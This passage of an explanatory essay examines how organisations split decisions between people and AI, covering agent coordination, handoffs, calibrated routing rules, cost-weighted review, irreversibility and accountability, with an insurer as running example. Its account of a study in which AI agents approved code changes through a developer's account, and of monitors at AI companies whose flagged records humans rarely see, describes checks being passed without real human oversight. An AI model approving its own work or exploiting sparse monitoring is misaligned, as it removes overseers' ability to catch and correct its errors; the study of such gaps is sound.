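The other explanation is that people can change how they handle email without asking anyone, but need their colleagues' agreement to change a meeting. If a summary spares one person from taking notes in an hour-long meeting of six, all six still spend the hour there. To halve the meeting, they would have to agree on what to leave out, and the summary may not help settle the disagreement they met to resolve.

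The data fit this second explanation somewhat better. Time in recurring meetings might have changed if people were using meetings differently, but it did not. Workers with Copilot were slightly more likely to arrive late or leave early, which they could do without anyone's agreement. But workers with more colleagues on Copilot did not change their meetings more than others. That counts somewhat against the explanation, though even in these teams only 37% of close colleagues had access on average, which may be too few to change a shared habit.

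The experiment tested an early assistant that drafted and summarised but did not arrange anything by itself, so it can't show how current agents would affect meetings. It suggests that giving individuals better tools won't remove coordination unless the group also changes how it works. Newer evidence from software teams supports this. In *Impacts of Generative AI on Agile Teams' Productivity* (2026), developers reported spending less time writing code together and more time reviewing and integrating it, so they still needed to collaborate, but on different tasks.

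### Agents that schedule, hand over and approve

Agents can now talk to each other directly, which might remove people from coordination altogether. Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this on scheduling in *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*. Each agent held one person's calendar, and together they had to arrange either separate meetings between a professor and several students or one meeting for a professor and several teaching assistants. The researchers ran each set-up ten times, either with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for every agent or with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 for one agent and GPT-5.4 for the rest.

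The agents often failed, even though they were honest and competent and any one of them could have solved the problem alone with all the calendars. In the group task with seven assistants, the group running only GPT-5.4 succeeded in 20% of runs, and the mixed group never succeeded. The professor's agent kept a separate conversation with each assistant and could not combine their answers. When it kept all the conversations in one shared memory, the mixed group's success rate rose to 90%.

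GPT-5.4 agents averaged 162 messages even when scheduling a meeting between one professor and one student, because they kept thanking each other and confirming after they had booked it. In the group task, a group chat cut these agents' messages by a factor of 20 to 25 but didn't reliably raise success, because agents replied to messages that newer ones had made outdated. Better models and simple rules about who speaks when could fix much of this. The exact percentages are uncertain because each set-up was run only ten times.

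Adding agents can create coordination work just as adding staff does. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) describes teams of eight coding agents working on a task with only enough parts for four. The four agents without a part sent 62% of the messages, because they had to ask the others for everything. For the insurer, one agent with access to the whole file may work better than a team that imitates the old departments.

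Handing work from an agent to a person creates its own problems, especially when it happens late. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment at Alibaba's shopping site Taobao in August 2024, with 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats. Some workers handled harder chats themselves while supervising an agent that handled simple ones. The others handled every chat without the agent. The agent made chats shorter but substantially lowered customers' ratings of the chats it was eligible to handle.

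When the agent had a technical problem it could not solve, the software alerted the worker, who generally kept up the quality of service. When the alert came because the customer was already frustrated, the worker did less to repair the damage, sending fewer messages, asking for less information and offering fewer solutions. Workers did better when they stepped in earlier on their own initiative. Pay may have contributed, because workers earned a quality bonus on the harder chats but only a payment per chat on the simple ones. But pay would not explain why they tried harder with technical problems, since both kinds of alert came from the simple chats.

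The workers also used the time they saved to focus on the harder chats, and switched away from them less often. Across all chats, service became faster and quality did not change materially. The agent handled less than a tenth of the volume and was much weaker than today's agents, so the size of these effects may be different now. Late handoffs are probably still a problem. If an agent sends a surgeon's office three wrong replies before passing the request to an insurance employee, the employee has to deal with a frustrated surgeon as well as decide the case.

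*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends that firms test handoffs directly by measuring how long a person takes to acknowledge the handoff and to gain competent control, how much information reaches them, and what the agent does in the meantime. The insurer's average time per request would not show any of these.

Agents can also give the approval, so a checkpoint may be passed without a person making the decision. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examined this at Bashi AI, a small London firm where Manji is technical lead. From 3 October 2026, the firm required someone other than the author to approve each change to its main code before it was merged. Developers and their agents merged 263 changes over the next two weeks, and all of them met the rule. But for 71 of them (27%), the only approval was one that an AI agent had submitted through Manji's account. Manji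 had made some of those decisions and left others to the agents, but kept no record of which.

At the largest AI companies, human review of agents' work has become rarer still. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) uses the companies' own reports to estimate how much of that work people see. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and staff review about 50 of them. That is no more than one in a million of all records, flagged or not. In the chaining model, a person checks the end of every chain, but at this scale software selects which chains people see, and an error that the monitors miss has almost no chance of reaching a human reviewer.

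## Choosing case by case when accuracy can be measured

An organisation that cannot have people check everything needs a routing rule, which sets whether a person or the machine decides each case. If the organisation can measure how often people and machines are right, it can give each case to whichever is more likely to get it right. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) studied eye photographs checked for damage from diabetes. Doctors made mistakes on about 5.5% of the photographs and an algorithm on about 4%. Dividing the photographs between them cut mistakes to about 3.5%.

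### Comparing people and machines at each probability

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) derives a routing rule for yes-or-no questions. The AI first gives a probability x that the answer is yes. This probability has to be calibrated, meaning that of all the cases the AI rates at 0.7, for example, 70% should turn out to be yes.

If the AI decides alone, it answers yes when x is above one half and no when x is below. Its probability of being right is the larger of x and 1 − x. At x = 0.7 it is right 70% of the time, and at x = 0.1 it is right 90% of the time.

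The researchers define V(x) as how often people are right when they decide after seeing the AI's probability x. If V(x) is higher than max(x, 1 − x), a person decides the case, and otherwise the machine does. To estimate V(x), an organisation needs cases with known answers and a record of how often people got them right at each value of x. It does not need to know how people reached their answers, because distrust of the machine, laziness and special knowledge matter only through their effect on accuracy.

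This rule would never bypass a perfectly rational person, because they could always copy the AI's answer and be right max(x, 1 − x) of the time. They would depart from it only when their own information made the other answer more likely, which could only raise their accuracy. Automation might still save them time, but it could not make the answers more accurate.

In practice, people can do worse than the AI even when they see its probability estimate. For example, the AI might rate a statement as 95% likely to be true, while a person does a quick search and feels sure it is false. If people's hunches are right less often than they think, they will make more mistakes by following those hunches than by copying the AI. The routing rule gives the AI the cases where people would do worse.

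### A test on fact-checking

Agarwal and his co-authors tested the rule on fact-checking, which people can do without training. In July 2024, 1,501 American adults each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia, about two-thirds of which were true. They earned a bonus for each correct answer and could search the web. They also saw a calibrated probability from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no web access.

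| AI's probability that a statement is true | AI alone is right | People who see the probability are right |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People were more accurate than the AI when it gave a probability close to one half, and less accurate when it gave one close to 0 or 1. The two were equally accurate at about 0.33 and 0.69. The best rule was therefore to automate every statement with a probability outside that range and leave the rest, a little under half of all statements, to people.

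The researchers used these results to predict how accurate several arrangements would be. In September 2024 they tested the predictions on 2,000 new people, each of whom judged eight statements under each of five arrangements. The 73.5% in the table is the first group's measured accuracy, and the figure for AI alone required no human test.

| Who decides | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
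| AI outside the band, people inside it with the AI's probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI outside a slightly narrower band, people inside it without the AI's probability | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything, with the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything, with one of three probabilities (low, middle or high) | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | not tested |
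| People decide everything without AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Every result came within 1.6 percentage points of its prediction. Routing was 1.6 points more accurate than AI alone and 2.6 points more accurate than assisted people. It also averaged about 20 seconds of people's time per statement instead of 45, because people never saw the automated statements. The insurer's managers would welcome a quicker process that is also slightly more accurate.

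The predictions were least accurate for people without AI, who did better than predicted. The researchers think the statements that were easy for the AI were also a little easier for people. Their method assumes people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, and this result suggests the assumption is only approximately true.

After the AI had judged the clear cases, showing people its probability for the others added only 0.2 points, too little to distinguish from chance. The AI's probability in these cases is not far from 50%, so it gives people little information. Nearly all the benefit came from dividing the statements between people and AI, rather than having both work on the same statement.

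That may be different in medicine. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read with and without AI. The AI, the radiologists alone and the radiologists with AI were each right about 92% of the time. Routing each question to either the AI or an unassisted radiologist brought no improvement. When the software could also choose a radiologist who saw the AI's answer, accuracy rose to as much as 97.5%, with people deciding 38% of cases. But the dataset is small, and the researchers had to treat several radiologists' readings as if they came from one person. The software also did just as well when its only input was the disease in question, so it may mainly have learned which option to choose for each disease.

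### Why people fell below the machine

The fact-checkers' main problem was overconfidence in their own information. They were wrong about 29% of the statements they called definitely false and 16% of those they called definitely true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while getting people to weight the AI's probability properly would have added only 0.1. People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's probability was 1 than when it was 0.5, but this reduced their accuracy only slightly.

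An earlier study, which two of the same researchers worked on, found the opposite pattern in radiologists, who judged their own ability well but gave the AI too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities and distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it. An insurer would therefore have to measure V(x) for its own reviewers, because a curve from online volunteers might not resemble theirs.

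Another possible remedy is to leave the decision with people but exaggerate the AI's probabilities, for example by showing 100% whenever the true figure is 75% or more. The researchers calculate that accuracy would reach 74.7%, close to that of routing, if people took the exaggerated figures at face value. But people would probably learn what the figures meant, and accuracy would then fall to 73.3%, slightly lower than if they had seen the true probabilities.

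### The same rule with a stronger model

V(x) describes people, so the researchers could combine it with another model's probabilities without recruiting anyone new. They did this for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, using 5,000 of the statements.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything, with the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
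| Best routing rule | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements that go to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With Sol, people would still decide roughly one in seven statements, but they would add almost nothing to accuracy. Most of these statements lie near the edges of the band, where people and the AI are about equally accurate. If each decision takes 45 seconds, people would spend roughly half an hour for each additional correct answer, compared with a quarter of an hour with GPT-4o. Letting people decide every statement would now lower accuracy by 3.4 points.

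Nobody has tested these predictions on people using Sol. The predictions are only right if people do as well on statements Sol can't settle as on those GPT-4o couldn't, which seems optimistic. GPT-4o was often unsure because it couldn't look things up, but people easily could. If Sol is still unsure after searching the web, the statement is probably hard for people too, so people may contribute even less than predicted.

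The answer key is also imperfect. Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them. Sol's true accuracy is therefore probably above 86.4%, and a gap of 0.3 points is much too small to measure reliably with this key.

### When one mistake is worse than another

The rule so far treats all mistakes as equally bad. That makes sense for fact-checking, but an insurer's wrong refusals do more harm than its wrong approvals. The insurer can therefore compare the expected harm from mistakes instead of accuracy, as the bank did with card payments.

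Let x be the AI's calibrated probability that a request is valid, meaning that the insurer ought to pay. Suppose, with invented figures, that a wrong refusal costs 10, a wrong approval costs 1 and the reviewer's time costs 0.1. The reviewer wrongly refuses 10% of valid requests and wrongly approves 20% of invalid ones. The expected costs are then:

- approving automatically: 1 × (1 − x)
- refusing automatically: 10 × x
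- sending the request to the reviewer: 0.1 + 10 × 0.1x + 1 × 0.2(1 − x), or 0.3 + 0.8x

| Probability that the request is valid | Approve automatically | Refuse automatically | Send to reviewer | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 9.50 | 1.06 | Approve automatically |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 2.00 | 0.46 | Send to reviewer |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.32 | Refuse automatically |

At x = 0.95, human review would mostly hurt patients. Of 100 such requests, 95 are valid, and the reviewer would wrongly refuse nine or ten of those while stopping four of the five invalid ones. At x = 0.2, human review is worth the time because automatic approval and automatic refusal are both risky.

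With these costs, the reviewer should see requests with probabilities between about 0.03 and 0.39. The insurer should automatically approve requests at x = 0.6, even though four in ten of them are invalid, because the reviewer's wrong refusals would do more harm than the wasted payments. If the insurer counted all mistakes equally and ignored the reviewer's time, the band would run from 0.18 to 0.89, and the reviewer would see those requests too.

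Raising the cost of a wrong refusal even further can narrow the band of requests that go to the reviewer. If a wrong refusal costs 100 instead of 10, the band shrinks to between 0.003 and 0.065, and the insurer approves everything above it automatically. This happens because the reviewer also refuses some valid requests, and each of those mistakes now costs more.

The result for x = 0.02 is harder to accept. Of 1,000 such requests, 20 are valid, and automatic refusal turns down all 20. A reviewer would approve 18 of them, but would also approve 196 invalid requests and spend time on all 1,000. By the formula, automatic refusal is still slightly better. If a wrong refusal cost 17, or if the reviewer wrongly approved 5% of invalid requests instead of 20%, the insurer should send these requests to the reviewer. Where the law forbids automatic denials, the insurer has to send them anyway, at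 an extra cost of about 0.12 per request.

The answer also depends on whose losses the insurer counts. If it gives a wrong refusal the same weight as a wrong approval, automatic refusal has the lowest loss at x = 0.2, with 0.20 compared to 0.28 for review. One in five patients in that group would then be wrongly refused without anyone looking at their file.

### High stakes do not guarantee a role for people

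It is tempting to think that a sufficiently serious decision should always go to a person. A formula in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) shows why this doesn't follow if the only aim is to reduce errors. Suppose the machine is right with probability q, an error costs L, a review costs c and a reviewed case still contains an error with probability r. Review is worthwhile only if

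q < 1 − r − c/L.

As the stakes L rise, c/L approaches zero, so the cost of review matters less. But r stays the same, because higher stakes do not make the same reviewer more accurate. If reviewers leave errors in 5% of cases, they cannot improve on a machine that is right 96% of the time, however serious the errors are. High stakes do justify paying for a better reviewer or a second opinion.

The accuracy of software and reviewers must be compared on the cases that reviewers receive. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) examines software that predicts whether a river will become dangerously warm for salmon. The software was right on 92.7% of days overall and on about 93% of the days that one routing rule sent for review. In simulations, overall accuracy fell when reviewers were right 90% of the time and rose when they were right 95% of the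 time.

Yu and colleagues also show how unequal harms change when each prediction needs review. They count a missed warm day as 100, a false alarm as 3 and a review as 1. If the reviewer is always right, a person should check a prediction that the river is safe when it has more than a 1% chance of being wrong, but a prediction of danger only when that chance is above 33%. Using one confidence threshold for both would send reviewers too many predictions of danger or too few predictions of safety.

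### Getting calibrated probabilities from language models

Everything so far depends on a good estimate of x. Agarwal and colleagues sorted GPT-4o's raw scores into 200 groups and replaced each score with the share of statements in its group that were true. They could do this because they had about 42,000 statements with known answers.

Very high and very low probabilities take the most data to calibrate. The insurer's rule refuses a request automatically at 0.02 but sends it to a reviewer at 0.04. Among 100 similar past requests, that is the difference between two valid ones and four, which could easily be luck. Yu and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained a separate program to estimate the risk of error. It ranked risky days slightly better than the original model's confidence did, but it had to recognise risks of about 1% from 1,195 days of data. It sent more days to reviewers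 than a rule based on confidence alone, and cost more overall.

Most recent work on routing with language models tries to find a better sign that an answer is wrong. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) notes that the confidence a model states in words is usually poorly calibrated. For content moderation, the researchers combined this stated confidence with other signals, such as the probabilities the model gave to each possible answer, and trained a small program to predict mistakes. With GPT-4o mini judging text, a simple rule based on those probabilities sent 331 of about 900 items to people. The trained program sent 148 and was much cheaper overall. Results were mixed on a harder set of videos in 12 languages, and for one Google model routing cost more than trusting the model every time.

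Even a better signal can leave people with a lot to check. In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026), a language model worked out which treatments 136 cancer patients had received. To bring the remaining error down to 5%, clinicians had to review 82% of patients if they picked them at random, 62% if they started where the model reported the least confidence, and 45% if they used the paper's own method.

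A signal for deciding which cases to send to a person may work for one model and fail for another. *Fail Fast, or Ask* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) used the length of a model's written reasoning as a sign of difficulty on hard mathematics problems. Sending the 7.5% of problems with the longest reasoning to a person cut the Qwen3 model's error rate from 3% to under 1%. The same rule did not reduce the error rate of OpenAI's o3. These models are now old, but an organisation would still have to retest its routing rule when it upgrades its AI.

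A company can also try a stronger model before turning to a person. *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a system that sends a question to a small model first, then to a larger one if the small model's confidence is low, and to a human expert only if the larger model's confidence is low too. On general and medical questions, this system was usually more accurate than either model alone, and cheaper.

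Confident mistakes are the most dangerous for all these methods, because a rule based on confidence lets confident answers through without review. *Confidently Wrong*, a 2026 paper on financial questions, measured how many confident mistakes reviewers would catch if they could check 20% of answers. Rules that used only the models' outputs caught between 7% and 25%. Checking answers at random would catch about 20%, so for this kind of mistake the rules were hardly better than chance and sometimes worse. Programs that read the models' internal activity caught 26% to 40%, but still missed most of them.

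Sometimes people choose which cases to delegate, as when a traveller decides which trips to book through an AI agent. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) shows that the most accurate agent may not be the most useful in this situation. Travellers can't see everything that makes a booking easy or hard for the agent, so they hand over whole categories of trips. If they always book business trips themselves, the designer should make the agent better at personal trips, even if it becomes worse at business ones.

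### Stable conditions and separate errors

A routing rule also depends on past accuracy predicting future accuracy. Yu and colleagues trained their software on one stretch of the Columbia River and applied it at ten other river stations, where it was wrong on 34% to 83% of days. A rule based on its confidence sent only 8% to 36% of those days to a reviewer. A separate check for unfamiliar conditions detected the change, but it flagged every day at every station. That was the safest response, but it saved no work. An insurer could face the same problem when surgeons adopt a new procedure, or when their offices learn which wording gets a request approved.

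Routing can also change a reviewer's accuracy, because a reviewer who used to see every request now sees only the doubtful ones and may come to expect different answers. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate this with a rule under which the AI marks likely true statements as true and people judge the rest without its help. If people behaved as they did when they saw every statement, they would get 61.2% of the rest right. But they would know that a larger share of these statements were false, and V(x) predicts that this would raise their accuracy to 65.3%. The insurer's figures of 10% and 20% for its reviewer's mistakes might also rise or fall once the reviewer saw only difficult requests.

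People also need to be right where the AI is wrong. In the fact-checking experiment, people's unaided answers were only weakly correlated with the AI's (0.13 for true statements and 0.20 for false ones). That is why they still got 62% right when the AI gave a statement a 50% chance of being true. They would have got 50% if they had known only what the AI knew.

Many studies of routing assume that the person is always right, which avoids this question. Zellinger and Thomson make that assumption, but point out that the important number is the expert's error rate on problems that are difficult for the model. In the insurer's example, suppose the reviewer wrongly refuses 30% of valid requests at x = 0.2, instead of the usual 10%, because these files are confusing for everyone. Review then costs 0.86, so automatic approval, at 0.80, is better. The insurer can't see this from the reviewer's average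 error rate, so it has to measure the error rate separately at each level of x.

People and AI can also make the same mistake because they use the same evidence. If an agent leaves a scan out of its summary, the AI may give the request a low probability and the reviewer may refuse it for the same reason. Letting reviewers open the original records would make their errors more independent of the AI's, but would use up some of the time that automated preparation saved.

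### Learning whether an answer was right

These measurements all require someone to eventually learn the correct answer. Routing makes this harder because an organisation often checks only the cases it sends to people. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a system of this kind. If the first few answers at a certain confidence level happen to be right, the system begins to accept such answers without review. It then gets no more evidence about them, so it never corrects an estimate that was too high.

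Their solution is to assume that the AI is less accurate than it has seemed so far, and to relax this assumption as experts check more cases. The system therefore sends more cases to people at first. It also accounts for how busy the experts are, because each new case makes the others wait longer. A request that would go to a reviewer on a quiet day might get an automatic answer when there is a backlog. That makes sense if delay is harmful, but two patients with identical files could then receive different treatment.

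The insurer could keep checking its estimates by sending reviewers a random sample of requests, including some that the AI would have decided alone. But reviewers can be wrong, and outcomes may not reveal their mistakes. If the insurer approves an operation, it may learn whether the patient recovered, but not whether physiotherapy would have worked as well. If it refuses and the patient goes without, nobody learns whether the operation would have helped. Appeals reveal some mistaken refusals, but many patients may never appeal.

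A panel of specialists could judge the sample instead, which would show how often the reviewers and the AI each agree with it. But specialists can disagree about whether a patient needs back surgery, and they can share the same mistaken beliefs. If they do, an AI trained on their past decisions would appear accurate because it repeated their mistakes, and the insurer would automate those mistakes without realizing it.

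## Reserving whole classes of decisions when accuracy cannot be measured

If nobody can find out which decisions were right, an insurer cannot assign each request to the AI or a person based on which is more likely to be right. It can still reserve a whole class of decisions for people, such as every refusal of cancer treatment, however confident the AI is. It needs a reason for this other than a measured error rate. One possible reason is that predicting the facts is different from judging how much they matter.

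### When better prediction calls for more judgement

Agrawal and colleagues model a choice between a safe action, which always pays S, and a risky one, which pays either a high amount R or a low amount r, where R > S > r. The risky action's payoff may differ between two possible states of the world. The decision maker has to spend time thinking to learn what the risky action would pay in either state. Before that, they know only the probability v that it would pay R in a given state.

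Suppose the insurer's employee can approve safe physiotherapy or a risky operation. The patient's pain is equally likely to come from a trapped nerve or a worn joint. The employee can learn the cause from a prediction, but needs judgement to work out whether an operation for that cause would be worth the risk and the months of recovery. Using invented numbers, say physiotherapy is worth 6 and, for each cause, the operation has a 40% chance of being worth 10 and a 60% chance of being worth 0.

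An employee who does not think about the payoffs should approve physiotherapy, because the operation is worth only 4 on average. That average is the same for either cause, so predicting the cause has no value without judgement.

If the employee does think it through, there is a 16% chance that the operation is better for both causes and a 48% chance that it is better for only one. Without a prediction, the employee should approve it only if it is better for both. A prediction lets them also approve it when it is better only for the cause this patient has, which raises the share of operations from 16% to 40%.

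| Average payoff | No thought | Thought costs nothing | Thought about each cause costs a tenth of the payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause unknown | 6 | 6.64 | 5.76 |
| Cause predicted | 6 | 7.60 | 6.84 |

In the last column, an employee who does not know the cause does better to accept a payoff of 6 without thinking, because they might spend the time on a cause the patient does not have. Once AI predicts the cause, thinking raises the payoff to 6.84, so better prediction makes judgement worthwhile.

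This happens only when judgement takes a moderate amount of effort. If it takes too much, nobody will exercise it, even with a perfect prediction. If it takes almost none, the employee can think about both causes anyway, so the prediction saves less effort.

### When better prediction lets a machine decide

So far, the employee's thinking has been used for only one decision. If they could work out once that an operation is right for every patient with a trapped nerve, the insurer could build that answer into its software, and a prediction would then be enough to settle the request.

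Agrawal and colleagues suggest that this is likeliest for common situations, where people already know the best action. Machines can also handle situations that nobody can predict, because the best anyone can do there is to apply a default. People are most useful in between, where AI can identify the situation but nobody has yet worked out what to do about it. An invented set of 100 requests shows how the numbers might change:

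| | Known answer: machine decides | Predictable but needs thought: person decides | Unpredictable: machine applies the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| After prediction improves | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| After the insurer writes down what its reviewers have learned | 75 | 10 | 15 |

The model therefore gives little support to the common idea that the most complex cases belong to people.

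It also implies that people will hand over some decisions they would have made better. If thinking used up a quarter of the payoff, the employee would get 5.70 by thinking and 6 by accepting the default, so they would accept the default even though thinking would have led to a better choice for 40% of patients. Accepting it is sensible when the same person pays for the thinking and benefits from it. But the insurer pays for its employee's time, and most of the benefit goes to the patient, so the insurer will probably delegate more than its patients would want.

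### Goals that nobody can write down

An insurer can put its judgement into software in this way only if it can say in advance what it wants. It can easily state what an operation costs, but it will struggle to say how much back pain a patient should put up with to avoid a risky one. Agrawal and colleagues point out that employers have the same difficulty when they write contracts. An employer often can't list the right action for every circumstance, so the contract instead sets out who may decide. Reserving a class of decisions for people similarly sets out who may decide when the right choice can't be specified in advance.

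The insurer could test whether it has this problem by writing down its rule, applying it to 50 old requests and asking several reviewers about the results. If the reviewers keep agreeing on exceptions that the rule leaves out, the rule misses part of the goal. If they disagree with each other, the insurer has no settled goal, and leaving the decision to people means a patient's treatment depends on which reviewer gets the file.

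A language model can partly avoid this problem by learning from examples or asking the patient, without a complete written rule. The case for keeping a person is strongest when people work out what they want while deciding, as a patient might when choosing between a longer life and a more comfortable one. The patient should keep that decision, rather than the insurer's employee, because the employee may know no more about the patient's wishes than the AI does.

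### Late outcomes and repeated errors

Some decisions can be judged right or wrong only after years, and others never can. Experience is a weak reason to leave these decisions to people, because people learn little from making decisions if they never find out how they turned out. Without known outcomes, no one can show whether the person or the machine decides better.

Slow feedback is more worrying when one system makes all the decisions. Suppose a system handles 2,000 patient requests a day and a misread rule makes it wrongly refuse 1% of them. The mistake harms 100 patients if complaints reveal it after five working days, but 10,000 if it goes unnoticed for 500.

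A group of people is less likely than a single system to make the same mistake in every case. Suppose 50 reviewers each handle 200 requests of a certain type a year, and each has a 5% chance of misreading a new rule and wrongly refusing all 200. On average, they wrongly refuse 500 requests. A single system with the same 5% chance of misreading the rule also averages 500, but it gets either none or all 10,000 wrong. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, the chance that they wrongly refuse even 2,000 requests is less than one in 1,000. Managers also get a warning when reviewers give different answers to the same kind of request.

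In practice, reviewers' mistakes are not independent, because reviewers attend the same training and read the same manual. A central system is also easier to correct, because the insurer can fix it once instead of retraining 50 people. Repetition is therefore a good reason to have a person approve the rule, to introduce it gradually and to check a sample of the results. It justifies involving a person in every case only when a fault would cause serious and permanent harm before anyone could find and fix it.

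### Acts that nobody can undo

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, illustrates the economic argument for caution about irreversible choices with a firm that can build a factory for $800. The factory would make one widget a year forever at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 today, and next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal probability. The firm cannot recover the $800 once it builds, and the interest rate is 10%.

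| Value in today's money | Price rises | Price falls | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | $800 | −$200 | $300 |
| Wait a year and build only if the price rises | $773 | $0 | $386 |

The firm should wait, because waiting gains $386 on average and building now gains $300. Being able to wait is therefore worth $86. Waiting loses a year's sales, but it lets the firm avoid building a factory it would regret. If the factory cost less than $642, the lost sales would matter more and the firm should build at once.

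The same reasoning applies to an operation. Suppose it is worth 10 units to a patient whose back would not heal by itself and does 4 units of harm to one whose back would, and that the two cases are equally likely. Operating now is worth 3 units on average. If the patient waits three months, the surgeon can see whether the back has healed and operate only if it has not. Even if the extra months of pain cut the benefit from 10 to 8, waiting is worth 4 on average. If the delay cut the benefit below 6, the surgeon should operate now.

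*Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to environmental cost-benefit analysis, explains that waiting has this value only if someone can learn something in the meantime. It also points out that both acting and waiting can have permanent effects. An insurer should therefore not treat refusal as the cautious choice, because a tumour may grow during the delay.

*Metis AI* (2026), a paper on which digital tasks resist automation, argues that AI systems tend to commit too early because they treat an irreversible choice as a single calculation. The criticism is fair for a system that considers only "operate" and "don't operate". But Pindyck also compares expected values, and he gets the right answer by adding "wait" to the options, which software can do too.

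Irreversibility is therefore a reason to pause, but it is a reason for a human checkpoint only if the person can use the pause to find something out. An employee may learn something the AI could not have known by phoning the surgeon or asking the patient to come back in a month, but gains very little by reading the agent's summary a minute after it was written.

### Someone who can answer for the choice

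People harmed by a decision often want someone to explain it and put it right. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of how institutions keep control of AI, describes what this requires: a way to record evidence against a decision, access to a responsible authority, a reasoned reply that others can review, and the power to act on it. An advisory panel does not meet this standard if its findings never reach the people who control the system.

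The insurer could test its process by following one complaint in which a surgeon's office shows that a refusal was wrong. It would check whether the person who takes the call can reverse the refusal, and whether that person, or someone they can reach, can change the rule that caused it. If the employee named on the letter can do neither, they are there to take the blame.

None of this requires a person to make every decision. The insurer could let AI answer requests and give a medical director the power to overturn its answers and switch it off. The insurer would still be responsible for the AI's refusals, just as it is for its employees' refusals. The need for someone to be answerable becomes a reason for a person to decide each case when an explanation afterward would come too late to help, or when the law already requires a named person to decide.

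### If models can learn what people value

A serious objection to all of these reasons is that keeping a decision with a person may make it worse, if capable models can learn what people value and weigh those values more consistently than a tired employee does. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) shows that it can be rational to delegate to a capable agent, even if its values are somewhat wrong, rather than to a perfectly aligned agent that can do less. For example, a patient might reasonably prefer a slightly flawed answer today to an ideal one in six weeks.

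Researchers have begun to explore AI that represents a person's own values. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) looks at an agent that acts as a patient's proxy in planning future medical care, in case the patient becomes too ill to speak for themselves. The study examines how people experience such an agent and what role they would give it, which is a separate question from whether the agent would choose as the patient would have.

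The evidence on consistency is better. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared three language models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The models' answers varied far less than people's. But the models did not balance the legal rule against what seemed just in the case, as people did. They largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to decide by justice. Asking them for reasons or showing them precedents made little difference.

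This rigidity can be an advantage. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes a study by Eric Posner and collaborators in which a war crimes defendant's good or bad personal qualities slightly influenced human judges but not AI. Many people would say a judge should ignore such qualities. Patients might also be glad if their insurer's system were unaffected by how politely their surgeon writes.

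Models seem less consistent when values conflict and there is no rule to follow. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave five models pairs of short stories about different kinds of wrongdoing, such as physical harm or disloyalty, and asked which was worse. If a model judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, no ranking of values could explain its choices.

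Each model judged 12 sets of stories. The models' preferences fitted a single ranking in 36 of the 60 sets. That fell to eight when the researchers required a model to favour one answer with at least 90% probability on every pair. Swapping which story came first changed the ranking, or the places where it broke down, in 26 of 30 comparisons. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did best, with a single ranking in 10 of its 12 sets, but swapping the stories changed its results in half of the comparisons.

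When the researchers averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a stable and very similar moral ranking. An insurer that tested its AI only on averages could therefore believe the AI had consistent values, even though its answer to a particular patient depended on the order of two sentences.

These results don't settle the objection. Wasson and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning and read their preferences from the first word of the answer, and a model that thinks before answering may do better. People also change their moral choices when the order changes. Both studies used models older than today's best, so AI's inconsistency may soon no longer be a reason to keep people in charge.

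### Consistency does not confer authority

Weighing values well does not give anyone the right to decide. Someone's twin might predict their vote perfectly for 30 years and still have no right to cast it for them. *Human-controllable AI* (2025), a review of how people can stay in control of AI, similarly argues that people must set the goals of AI systems and keep final authority over crucial choices, especially those about life, safety and social justice. It adds that their choices must shape the outcome, which a routine signature does not do.

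This reply succeeds when the decision belongs to a particular person or body. A patient's consent to an operation matters partly because it is the patient's body, and a better guess about what the patient would say does not replace asking. The reply also succeeds when citizens disagree about values but have agreed on who will settle the matter, as with courts and parliaments. Even a model that weighed everyone's values with perfect consistency would need a set of weights, and the people who lost out could fairly ask who had chosen those weights.

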